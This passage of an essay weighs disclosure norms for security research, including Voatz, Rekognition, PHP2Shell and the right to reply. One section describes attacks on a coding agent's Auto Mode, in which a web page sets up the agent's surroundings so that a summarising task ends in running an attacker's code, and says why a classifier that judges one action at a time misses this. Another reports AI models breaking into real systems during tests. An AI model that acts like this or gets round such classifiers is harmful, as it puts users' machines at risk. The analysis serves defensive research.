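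Under these assumptions they found that an attacker who controlled a voter's phone could disable the malware detection with four lines of code, then read or change the vote. An attacker could guess the user's eight-digit PIN in about two days with a laptop. Someone watching the network could sometimes work out a vote from the size of the encrypted message, and whoever controlled Voatz's server could alter votes.

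The researchers disclosed the flaws anonymously through CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. On 5 February a summary reached the security firm Trail of Bits, which was already conducting its own audit. According to Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform*, Voatz had commissioned the audit jointly with Tusk Philanthropies, which had helped pay for elections that used the app. On 11 February, Trail of Bits told Voatz that its initial check had confirmed the flaws. The MIT researchers published under their own names two days later, and Voatz published a rebuttal the same day.

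Voatz objected that the researchers had studied a version "at least 27 versions old", that their app had never completed a transaction with the company's servers, and that they had "fabricated an imagined version" of those servers. It also accused them of trying to disrupt elections and spread fear. The three objections fall under version and server-side defences in the table above, and either kind could have been a good argument.

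Edwards, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Voatz Security Assessment*, answered the objections for Trail of Bits. They compared the old code with the current code and found two minor security-relevant changes, neither of which substantially affected MIT's claims. They agreed that the app had never connected to Voatz, but replied that building a stand-in server is standard practice when interacting with the real one might lead to legal action. They wrote that the MIT findings were mainly about the phone app and didn't rely on close knowledge of the servers.

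That last defence is a little generous, because the MIT paper did argue that whoever controlled the server could change votes. The researchers inferred this from the app without seeing the server, so Voatz's objection on this point had some merit until Trail of Bits read the server's code.

| MIT's claim | What Trail of Bits found | What the inside view added |
|---|---|---|
| The size of an encrypted message can reveal a vote | Voatz said it had added padding to hide the size, but the auditors couldn't find it in the app's code | The repair might exist in code they didn't receive |
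| A network operator can block ballots | Confirmed | The voter would normally notice that no receipt arrived |
| An attacker can disable the malware detection | Confirmed by building such an app | Voatz seemed to have added no further protection since the version MIT tested |
| Someone in control of the phone can change the vote | Confirmed | The voter could detect the change from the receipt |
| An attacker with access to the app's storage can crack the PIN | Confirmed | Related flaws might let the attacker vote as the user |
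| Whoever controls the server can alter, expose or discard votes | Confirmed | Altering a vote already cast also requires control of the blockchain, but the server held the credentials for it |

Voatz's missing context therefore overturned none of the six claims, though it did qualify some of them. Voters get receipts, for example, which matters for judging how an attack would play out in an election. If Voatz had checked a draft and confined itself to the facts, the paper could have included these points. Instead, the company attacked the method as a whole, two days after its own auditors had confirmed the flaws.

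The MIT researchers overestimated one part of the product, its malware detection. They showed that an attacker could get around it, but a review after the 2018 election, summarised by Edwards and colleagues, found that it was not switched on during the West Virginia pilot. The researchers had also wondered whether the detection service might confirm to Voatz that it was running, which would have made their attack harder. The auditors found that the server used only a blacklist, which turned away devices with known problems but didn't require proof that a device was clean.

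The full audit produced 79 findings, a third of them high-severity. Forty-eight were technical, and 31 came from an analysis of the system's design and operation. When Trail of Bits examined the company's repairs in late February, Voatz had fully addressed eight of the technical findings and partly addressed six, leaving 34 unaddressed.

Trail of Bits also lacked context, even though it had permission and a contract. Voatz never supplied the code for the portal that officials used to audit elections. It provided a server for live testing on the second-to-last scheduled day and asked the auditors not to attack it in ways that might disturb other audits. Someone had also deleted 883 files from the server's code just before delivery. Most were data for setting up databases, but some were documentation that would have helped. Earlier reviewers had seen even less. One firm examined the phone apps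 in July 2018 and reported four low-severity problems. No review before Trail of Bits had looked for flaws in the server's software.

The Voatz case can't show how often outsiders are right, because it is a single case and people remember it partly because the outsiders turned out to be right. It does show that a company can truthfully list several things a study lacked without refuting any of its findings. Voatz would have given a more useful reply by naming a claim and explaining which unseen part of the system made it false.

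### Whether a default setting is fair to test

Amazon had a better argument of this kind in 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs, and the service wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two fifths of the false matches.

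Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for less serious purposes but that police should use at least 95%, a figure it soon raised to 99%. It said it had run a similar test at 99%, with a much larger collection of faces, and that the service had not wrongly matched any member of Congress.

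Both results can be correct. A higher threshold removes false matches but also misses more true ones, so a police force can't tell from Amazon's result of zero how many suspects it would fail to find. The ACLU's search falsely matched 28 of 535 members, about 5%, but it involved more than 13 million comparisons between pairs of faces. If each of the 28 had one false match, the service made about two false matches per million comparisons. A police force searching a larger collection at the same threshold should expect more false matches per search, because each search involves more comparisons.

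Testing the default seems fair to me-too customers, so to speak: the ones who take a product as it comes.

Many buyers will never change the developer's default setting, so a study of that setting shows what they will get. A developer that thinks a setting is dangerous for police can refuse to offer it to them or warn them when they select it.

A default is a poorer basis for claims about a particular group of users, since they may have changed it. The ACLU was warning about police use, so the settings police used mattered. In January 2019, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, a well-known user of Rekognition, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold, which means it wasn't applying the 99% Amazon recommended. Other police forces may have worked differently, and the ACLU didn't have this information in 2018.

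The ACLU could have avoided most of the dispute by reporting results at several thresholds. The service returns a score with every match, so the ACLU could have counted how many of the 28 false matches scored above 95% or 99% without running the search again. Readers would have known whether the false matches disappeared at the thresholds Amazon recommended. IBM's disagreement with Raji and Buolamwini was also mainly about a threshold.

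Amazon could have supplied its recommendation before publication if the ACLU had asked. That would have improved the study, but it would not have given the ACLU a reason to drop the result at 80%, the product's default setting.

### Two tests of Claude Code's Auto Mode

In August 2026, two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced success rates of zero and roughly 60 to 80%, and both results appear to be accurate. Claude Code used to ask the user before running many commands. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions, allowing those that seem safe and blocking those that seem dangerous.

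Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 scenarios that used outside material to try to turn the agent against its user, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto Mode, including Opus 5.

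Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi and had no part in that test, then tried his own attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that a request to summarise a web page could end with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. Rehberger put the success rate at 60 to 80% and said the sample was small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two forms of a variant.

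Five runs give a very poor estimate of an attack's success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and the 80% in the headlines comes from four successes in five runs. But five runs are plenty to show that the attack works. If its true success rate were 4%, three or more successes would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

The zero is also less precise than it looks. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are much more alike than runs of ten different scenarios. Treating the 72 scenarios as the sample gives a weaker limit, under which up to about 4% of scenarios of this type could succeed.

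Even the weaker limit applies only to attacks like those that Trajectory Labs tried. Let *q* be the share of real attacks that resemble the tested ones, let *p* be the success rate of those attacks, and let *r* be the success rate of all the others. The overall success rate is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

The test shows that *p* is small but provides no information about *r*, and more runs of the same 72 scenarios wouldn't provide any. If 5% of attacks were of some untested kind and 60% of those succeeded, the overall rate would be 3% even if *p* were zero. An attacker who knows which kind works will use only that kind, which makes *q* zero and the overall rate equal to *r*.

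Rehberger's attack does seem to have been different. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) first described it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the agent never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that a reasonable action had a harmful result. Crosley argues that a classifier that judges actions one at a time will tend to miss such an attack, because no single action looks wrong.

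Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while Rehberger designed his for the product he was testing, as a serious attacker would. Anthropic also reports that the scenarios succeeded only 0.09% of the time against its latest models with Auto Mode's protection switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 runs. With so few successful attacks to block, the test could show very little about how much protection the classifier added.

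Other figures in the same announcement better show the classifier's limits. After improvements, it still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research had devised to defeat it. In another experiment, it blocked 89% of plainly dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same commands as approval prompts caught 13.6%. Auto Mode may well be safer than a tired user who clicks "approve", and Rehberger's result doesn't contradict that.

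Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. According to Crosley, the company closed the report as "Informative". It called Auto Mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said that users who need a real security boundary should isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network access. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, summarises the answer as "working as designed". Anthropic's response clarifies the threat model, which bears on whether the product is unsafe, but it doesn't refute the demonstration. Rehberger also recommends isolation.

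This answer to the charge of carelessness is only partly convincing. The announcement did warn that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But Rehberger notes that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had said publicly that layered defences could bring such attacks close to zero. Willison quotes a Twitter user named Thariq, who commented on the announcement that it should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and a way to send information out. A customer who had read these remarks could reasonably have expected more than a convenience feature.

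In early September Anthropic released updates that narrowed what Auto Mode approves by itself. Crosley points out that Anthropic didn't say in the release notes whether the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack, so the figures for the August product may not apply to later versions.

Anthropic was an outsider to one of the products in its own comparison, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Trajectory Labs found that 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex in its equivalent mode. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of that mode the week before, which might change the results. The testers also gave both agents the same substitute browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own. Anthropic therefore advised readers to treat the figures as measurements of the underlying models, not of complete products. The chatbot example had the same limitation,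 but here Anthropic disclosed it.

### 1Password's study of AI patches

Some findings are wrong for reasons unrelated to missing internal context. In 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study of how well AI models repair software vulnerabilities. As its main result, 1Password reported that 54% of AI-generated patches failed to fix the vulnerability, added a new one, or both. It also criticized claims about Patch the Planet, an OpenAI security project. News outlets had covered the study and companies had included it in their security plans before critics responded.

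*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists errors in FLAWED that anyone could have found in the published text, without access to a model's internals or OpenAI's records. A diagram lacked markings that its caption described. FLAWED also treated 2.8 as roughly 4, claimed that there was very little earlier work while leaving out an obvious example from Meta, and used the term "peer review" for comments from three industry colleagues.

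The lack of a proper comparison with human programmers is more serious. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study offered only an impression of how well people do. On the two codebases where readers could check a human repair, the first human repair was defective too. Two cases prove little about programmers in general, but without a baseline the 54% can't show that AI patches are worse than human ones. These errors don't support the accusation of disinformation in flyingpenguin's title, because a weak study design isn't evidence of an intention to deceive.

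The study named only engineers from Trail of Bits as participants in Patch the Planet, but OpenAI also credits the firms Calif and HackerOne. OpenAI could have corrected this mistake if the authors had asked. Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in the project, also published one of the critiques of the study, and both Hussain and the study's authors had worked there.

Configuration also played some part. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 1Password acknowledges feedback that its constraints, including default tool settings and cost limits, may have held the tools back. As with Rekognition, results at the default settings are useful to people who use those settings, but they don't show the tools' best performance. An AI developer reviewing a draft might have suggested other settings, but it would have had less reason than an independent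 statistician to insist on a fair human baseline, particularly if the comparison might make its product look worse. 1Password has since released all 6,480 patches, so other researchers can regrade them without asking either company.

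## Whether advance notice protects users

A correct finding can put people at risk, depending on when the researcher publishes it. If the researcher with the leaking email assistant tells the developer and waits, engineers may close the leak before any attacker learns of it. If the engineers are slow and an attacker finds the leak first, her silence will only have delayed a warning that customers could have acted on. Supporters and opponents of advance notice mostly accept both points, but they disagree about how fast developers and attackers work and how many users would heed a warning.

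### The chance that an attacker finds the flaw first

Suppose that attackers have a chance *r* of finding the flaw by themselves in any given week, and that the developer repairs it at the end of an embargo of *T* weeks. The chance that attackers find it during the embargo is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

| Length of embargo | If *r* = 1% | If *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 4% | 34% |
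| 9 weeks | 9% | 61% |
| 13 weeks (about 90 days) | 12% | 75% |

These figures slightly overstate the risk of long embargoes, because an attacker who finds the flaw in the last week has little time to use it. During a 13-week embargo, attackers would have the flaw for an average of 0.9 weeks at the lower rate and 6.3 weeks at the higher one.

If the researcher publishes everything immediately, attackers can use the flaw for all 13 weeks, but users who act on the warning are safe. At the lower rate, immediate publication leaves users better off on average only if more than 93% of them act on the warning. At the higher rate, more than 52% must act. Hardly any warning reaches 93% of a product's users. Reaching half is conceivable for a tool that professional programmers use, but unlikely for a consumer email assistant.

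Those thresholds apply only if publicity doesn't make the developer work faster. If publicity halved the repair time, the thresholds would fall to about 87% and 3%. At the higher rate, publishing would be better even if almost nobody acted on the warning. It therefore matters a great deal whether publicity or private notice got the face-recognition services fixed, but the Gender Shades figures can't show which did.

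A warning that leaves out the technical details is a compromise, since it shows attackers where to look without explaining how to exploit the flaw. If it doubled their weekly chance of finding the flaw without changing the repair time, it would help users on average when more than 48% of them acted on it, assuming the lower rate, or more than 32%, assuming the higher one. Both thresholds are well below those for full publication.

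The formula covers only independent discovery, so it ignores leaks. Adding a 2% weekly chance of a leak raises the 13-week risk at the lower rate from 12% to about a third. The formula also assumes that attackers don't know of the flaw when the embargo starts and that the repair works completely. A partial fix for an AI flaw may stop some versions of an attack and miss others, in which case attackers can still use what is eventually published. If no patch can remove the flaw, the chance of discovery approaches certainty the longer everyone waits.

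### Duplicate discoveries on the oss-security list

Nobody knows the value of *r*, but maintainers of open-source software have reason to think that AI has raised it. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, started a debate on the public mailing list oss-security that ran until late May. He wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could trivially rediscover a flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws.

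Others had seen duplicate reports. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that maybe a third of the project's valid security bugs were reported more than once.

Bagnall's figure allows a rough guess at *r*. If all the second reports had arrived within 13 weeks of the first, honest researchers would be rediscovering flaws at a rate of about 3% a week. But Bagnall gave no dates, and attackers may put more or less effort into searching than the people who report flaws. Attackers also don't announce what they find, so maintainers can count only the duplicate reports from honest researchers.

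Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux maintainer, wrote that embargoes "now play against security" (Tarreau 2026). He releases fixes at once and leaves unneeded details out of the accompanying notes. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that maintainers should refuse embargoes on flaws found with public models, because they can't know who else has run the same search. Stanley said that handling a flood of reports in private was causing more accidental leaks, and that handling them in public would let more volunteers help.

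Stanley also passed on objections from colleagues. Public models are slow and expensive to run, so rediscovery may be possible but not trivial. Some maintainers feared that details they typed into an AI service while writing a fix would end up in its training data. But new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than Stanley's 90-day maximum embargo.

Bagnall raised a better objection, that language models also make it easier to turn a published patch into an attack, so it matters more that everyone who needs the patch gets it at the same time. This is a good reason to coordinate the release once a fix exists, but it doesn't justify months of silence beforehand.

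In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed to Tarreau a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, people who find a bug with AI's help must now treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". They post a fix and a description openly but send the reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, only to the maintainers. For bugs that are still secret, maintainers may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. That period begins when the fix is ready, whereas Project Zero's begins when it reports the flaw.

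### The leak before PHP's emergency fixes

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its maintainers were about to release fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, when the news leaked. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside audit turns up one of the two flaws, but no fix follows |
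| 27 August 2026 | A private advisory on the more widely discussed flaw opens |
| 25 September | Maintainers start reviewing a proposed fix |
| 17 October | Amazon detects an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The news leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day ahead of schedule |

Several disclosures broke the embargo. An anonymous forum post and a screenshot of the attack tool spread on social media, and the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the user had not known about any restriction. In *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, Gooding (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, which supplies patched software, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief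 executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) found those reports unconvincing and thought the early release was a mistake.

Attackers seem to have known something before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt on 17 October. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) adds that Amazon was unsure whether such attempts succeeded on real systems, and that the evidence doesn't show that the attackers used AI. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began only after the patches came out. That would be expected if Bagnall is right, though the publicity alone could also explain it.

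The leak warned users, but poorly. Daubois writes that people were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details they needed to decide what to do. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that affected only the second flaw. For the first, the maintainers' advisory recommended removing PHP's memory limit as a stopgap, a counterintuitive step that Daubois saw in none of the write-ups. Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

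Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

The embargo seems to have been worthwhile even though the news leaked after 54 days, one day before the fixes came out. The main repair changed 390 files, so if the researchers had published everything in August, websites might have been exposed to a public attack for weeks with no patch.

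The aftermath of the 2024 audit is a better argument against private notice. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security team worked by consensus and feared that any fix might break other software. Nobody had yet shown that the bug let attackers take over a server, and work stalled and restarted for months. Then a new group of researchers used AI to help build a working attack. The maintainers had known about the bug for about two years, but they fixed it only when faced with that demonstration and a release date.

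### What carries over to AI products

When a developer repairs a hosted assistant, attackers have no patch to study and customers don't have to install anything. Bagnall's argument for releasing a patch everywhere at once therefore matters less for these products, unless several companies have built on the same model.

Linux maintainers ask people who find bugs to write a fix, but an outsider who studies a hosted assistant can't, because she has never seen its code. When Tarreau releases a fix without the details of the bug, users can install it that day, but if the outsider publishes a warning without details, her readers can only stop using the product or change how they use it. Linux treats bugs found by AI as public. That rule works largely because a fix can be released with the news, so it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to chatbots.

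The risk of rediscovery does carry over. Anyone with a subscription can attack the same assistant, and a language model can write the prompts. Attackers have also begun to use AI to find flaws in AI software. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, summarises Amazon's account of a September campaign against universities in East Asia. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source system of AI agents that look for ways into computers. The agents tried more than 30,000 login combinations against one server without success. They then turned to an AI application for medical imaging and found a flaw that, as far as Amazon could tell, nobody had reported. They went from mapping the application's interface to writing files of their choice on the server in about 11 minutes.

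The eleven-minute figure isn't enough to calculate *r*, because nobody knows how many other products such agents have attacked without success. But it makes a rate close to zero hard to believe for AI software exposed to the internet.

Much AI software, including coding agents and the servers that connect them to other tools, also runs on customers' machines. The experience of PHP applies almost directly to this software, because customers have to install each fix and attackers can compare the old version with the new one.

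### What developers have done with private reports

Notice protects users only if the developer acts on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recounts how Boucher and colleagues showed that a single invisible character could disrupt commercial language systems, but got little response from the systems' makers. These academics wrote before most developers had mentioned AI in their disclosure policies, so their experience is weak evidence of how a large developer would respond now.

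In May 2026, AI models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems during tests by Irregular, a security firm. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation. Irregular told the four developers about the breaches in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, with Google last, in September.

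Irregular was a contractor, and the fault lay in a test environment, so customers had nothing to patch. The case is still relevant to flaws that several developers share. Because each company chose its own disclosure date, the public at first heard what looked like several unrelated breakouts by different models. Constantin points out that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, while one badly configured test environment is better evidence of how the companies manage a supplier. A joint statement in August could have explained the shared cause without revealing anything useful to attackers.

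The security firm Alt Security had mixed results when it reported flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, the standard that OX Security had criticised. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported in November that developers had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Amazon Web Services handled its flaw well, publishing a bulletin in October that told customers to upgrade and thanked the researcher.

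A firm that follows coordinated disclosure publishes a flaw after the fix, so its public flaws will mostly be repaired ones whatever the cause. Working out whether publicity got the five flaws fixed would require the dates of each report, fix and publication. Alt Security also said that, once it started using AI, its researchers needed only three days to speed up their search in this way. Attackers could do the same, so the unrepaired flaws may not stay secret for long.

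Some software no longer has a maintainer to notify. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers that appear in their training data, and that serious flaws in these servers remain unfixed. An embargo on such a flaw would protect nobody. Researchers would do better to warn users and ask the companies that make the coding agents to block the installation.

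### Choosing a deadline

Syed and Khan treat the timing of disclosure as a policy decision, with no single timetable that suits every case. They propose separate rules for a private report, a public advisory and an emergency notice that gives only the details people need to defend themselves. They tested software that enforces such rules on 675 invented cases. The tests show that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules would make users safer. Preparing a limited emergency notice is useful even without the software.

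| Approach | Who sets the date | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | The researcher, in advance | The developer can't stall | The repair takes longer than the deadline, and attackers learn of a working flaw |
| Negotiated embargo | The researcher and developer, or a coordinator | The date can fit the repair | The developer keeps asking for more time while the risk of leaks and rediscovery grows |
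| Immediate warning with details withheld | The researcher | Users can protect themselves straight away | Attackers learn where to look, and readers can't check the claim |

A short fixed deadline suits a bug that one developer can patch. If attackers have a 10% chance of rediscovering the bug each week, cutting the embargo from 13 weeks to four, roughly the change that Project Zero plans to complete by 2028, reduces the risk of rediscovery from 75% to 34%. Users benefit only if developers also repair faster. Many can, at least for hosted products. Anthropic took four days to fix the main problem that RyotaK reported. The researcher with the leaking mailbox might therefore give the developer 30 days and publish earlier if the fix arrives sooner. If she learns that attackers are already using the flaw, she should warn users immediately, because the flaw is no longer much of a secret.

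A flaw in many companies' models is harder to handle, because some companies need more time than others and each extra company that is told might leak it. A negotiated embargo makes sense if a coordinator runs it, sets one date for everyone and limits extensions. The coordinator should also write a warning at the start, with advice that engineers have tested, in case the flaw becomes public early. PHP's users spent a day following bad advice partly because the good advice was still in a private advisory. If the companies can't agree on a date, the coordinator can publish the warning and hold back the attack prompts until most companies have acted.

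When the developer calls the behaviour intended and won't change it, there is no fix to wait for, so the researcher should warn users at once. She should still tell the developer, since doing so takes little effort and may change its mind. Whether the warning should include the full method depends on who could use it. Companies that run the product may need the details to build their own defences, and other researchers need them to check the claim. A prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon has far fewer legitimate uses, so she could reasonably withhold it permanently.

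## Whether fairness gives the developer a right to reply

Embargoes and deadlines exist to protect users, but a study can also hurt the developer. If the researcher with the leaking email assistant reports that it is unsafe, customers may cancel their subscriptions before they hear the company's side. Some people therefore think that fairness requires researchers to consult the developer before they publish. They argue that anyone whom a factual claim may harm should have a chance to correct it first, and that asking takes little effort.

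The fairness argument justifies, at most, letting the developer comment before publication. The developer can point out errors or prepare a reply, and the researcher then decides what to publish. Justifying a veto would also require assuming that the developer should judge its own product, which is much harder to defend.

### How the argument fares in four cases

Findings can harm any developer, but some can defend themselves much better than others. A large company has a press office, and journalists will report what it tells them, so its answer can reach most readers within a day. Someone who maintains an open-source tool alone may first hear about a study from angry users. By the time he has checked the claims, most people who read them will have lost interest.

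A chance to correct a claim matters most when the claim might be wrong. The developer could add little about a leak that the study has already demonstrated, but a great deal about whether it had been careless. Its interest in accuracy also has to be weighed against other people's interests. If attackers are already using the flaw, a customer who loses her mail to them while the developer drafts a statement is worse off than a developer that has to reply a day late.

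Asking is a small burden if it takes one email with a deadline. The burden is greater if the developer has a record of threats, although the researcher may be able to make contact through someone else, as the MIT team did with Voatz. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the email takes the researcher no more effort than usual, but users remain exposed while she waits for an answer. The premise about the burden of asking should therefore include the burden on everyone affected.

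A lone maintainer seems to have the best claim to be heard. A large company has a good claim when a study accuses it of misconduct, but a weaker one when the study only demonstrates a leak. A developer that threatens researchers makes consultation risky, so it can hardly complain when they don't consult it. In an emergency, a researcher can email the developer at the same time as she publishes.

### What journalists and security conferences expect

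Journalism codes also call for giving people a chance to respond. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, tells reporters to "diligently seek" the people they cover and let them respond to criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasters, says that anyone facing significant allegations in a programme should normally get an "appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". Most British newspapers follow the Editors' Code, which requires them to give people a "fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies" when this is reasonably called for. A newspaper can meet this duty after publication, when the damage may already have happened.

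Reporters usually put the allegations to a company without showing it the draft. This is a useful precedent for researchers because it lets the company answer every factual claim without negotiating the wording.

Few of these norms amount to a legal right. Brazil's constitution guarantees a reply in proportion to the offence. But in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had attacked. In *Mosley v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights declined to require newspapers to warn people before publishing details of their private lives, partly because such a duty might deter serious reporting. These cases concern newspapers, but they show why a strong ethical reason to ask for comment need not become a legal duty.

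Security conferences mostly expect authors to act on the vulnerabilities they find, rather than to offer the developer a reply. USENIX Security, one of the main academic conferences in the field, has asked authors who find vulnerabilities to explain what they have done about them, such as telling the vendor. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has suggested 45 to 90 days' notice before publication. These rules aim to protect the people who use the product. An author could follow them fully and still publish an accusation of negligence that the company had never seen.

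### The debate over showing organisations a draft

Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, have argued about this in more detail because they often criticise one another's charities on a shared forum. In March 2023 Jeff Kaufman proposed in *Run Posts By Orgs* (jefftk, 2023) that critics should generally let an organisation review a draft first, unless the matter was very urgent. Kaufman thought a week was usually enough, and that the critic could refuse to make changes or allow further delays.

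Kaufman's main reason is that many people who see a criticism never see an answer that appears days later, so an organisation that gets no warning must either put aside other work to reply quickly or accept the damage. One of Kaufman's examples was a post that questioned a $1.6 million grant by the charity Founders Pledge. Kaufman thought it read like an exposé of corruption, and that without a quick answer many readers would have formed a view that even the post's author agreed was wrong. Another participant thought the post showed only that someone had looked for information and not found it.

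Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong raised several good objections to *Run Posts By Orgs*. One wrote that people who feel harmed by an organisation may prefer to stay silent rather than give it advance notice of their criticism. They may also be afraid to say that they are afraid. Once a community expects critics to show their drafts, anyone who doesn't can seem to be acting in bad faith, even if they had a good reason. Kaufman accepted part of this and added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation.

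Another commenter asked whether people should also show *favourable* posts to an organisation's biggest critics. Kaufman liked the idea but didn't know how to do it. It is a good question for AI research, because developers have little reason to correct errors that favour them. If researchers wrongly report that an assistant is safe, thousands of people could connect their mailboxes to it, and fairness to those people seems to call for a check by someone who doubts the result.

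The blogger dynomight argues in *Arguing without warning* that critics owe their targets no notice at all. In dynomight's view, careful criticism is already scarce, so people should make it easier to produce, and most authors respond badly to questions anyway. dynomight wrote several times to ask for figures missing from an education study and got no answer. Two better-known writers then took up the matter, also without success.

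dynomight's more original point is that settling a disagreement in private can deprive readers of it. Suppose a researcher doubts a company's safety claim, asks about it, accepts the answer and drops the subject. Readers with the same doubt never see the answer, and readers who would have found the answer unconvincing never learn that there was a doubt. A researcher can avoid this by publishing the question and the answer together. That makes it a better argument against private settlements than against asking.

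dynomight also says that a critic should aim at what someone wrote, and that it doesn't matter what the author privately meant. This works well for an essay, since all of it is on the page. It works less well for a product whose servers and filters are out of sight. Vaintrob (2023), in *Productive criticism*, makes the relevant distinction: critics are more likely to be wrong about work that isn't entirely public, because the people who did it know things that outsiders don't. A researcher who finds a mistake in a company's published safety report could therefore reasonably criticise it without warning. She has more reason to ask before claiming that the company never ran a test.

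Vaintrob favours a week or two of notice as a "soft norm", which the forum would not ban people for skipping, and warns that long delays can block criticism without anyone openly forbidding it. The norm assumes that critic and target want the same things, so Vaintrob thinks that someone who objects to McDonald's serving meat needn't write to McDonald's first. Most AI developers fall between McDonald's and a fellow charity, because they sell a product for profit but many of their engineers want to know about its flaws. The forum's norm is therefore a model for how to consult a developer, but weaker evidence that researchers have a duty to do so.

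The forum has some practical advice on how to ask. *Poll advance notice of critical posts* defines meaningful notice as enough time for the target to have a reasonable chance of replying when the criticism appears, with no duty on the critic to negotiate or make changes. It covers criticism that could materially damage a reputation if read without a response, not mere disagreements. In *Request for guidance*, a dispute over how long a charity should have to answer a draft, one participant recommended about a week, a definite publication date, and a clear statement of whether the critic is willing to discuss changes. A critic who replied to Vaintrob described putting the target's answers in boxes inside the published text, which gave the target the last word but no control over anything else.

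Another commenter replying to Vaintrob said that organisations should answer questions earlier, because it is annoying to discover new facts once a draft is finished. The same commenter knew of an organisation that had promised confidentiality and then, apparently by mistake, forwarded a draft to the person its author wanted to keep it from. A developer that wants to see drafts should at least name someone who will answer technical questions and keep both the questions and the answers from its lawyers unless there is a real legal problem.

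### How three indexes have consulted AI companies

Several groups that publish comparisons of AI companies have together asked dozens of companies for comment. Their studies mostly concern what companies disclose, so they are an imperfect guide to security research, but they give some idea of what happens when researchers ask.

| Index | What researchers asked companies for | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
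| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | A report on 100 indicators, and later a response to draft scores | 7 of the 23 companies contacted sent reports |
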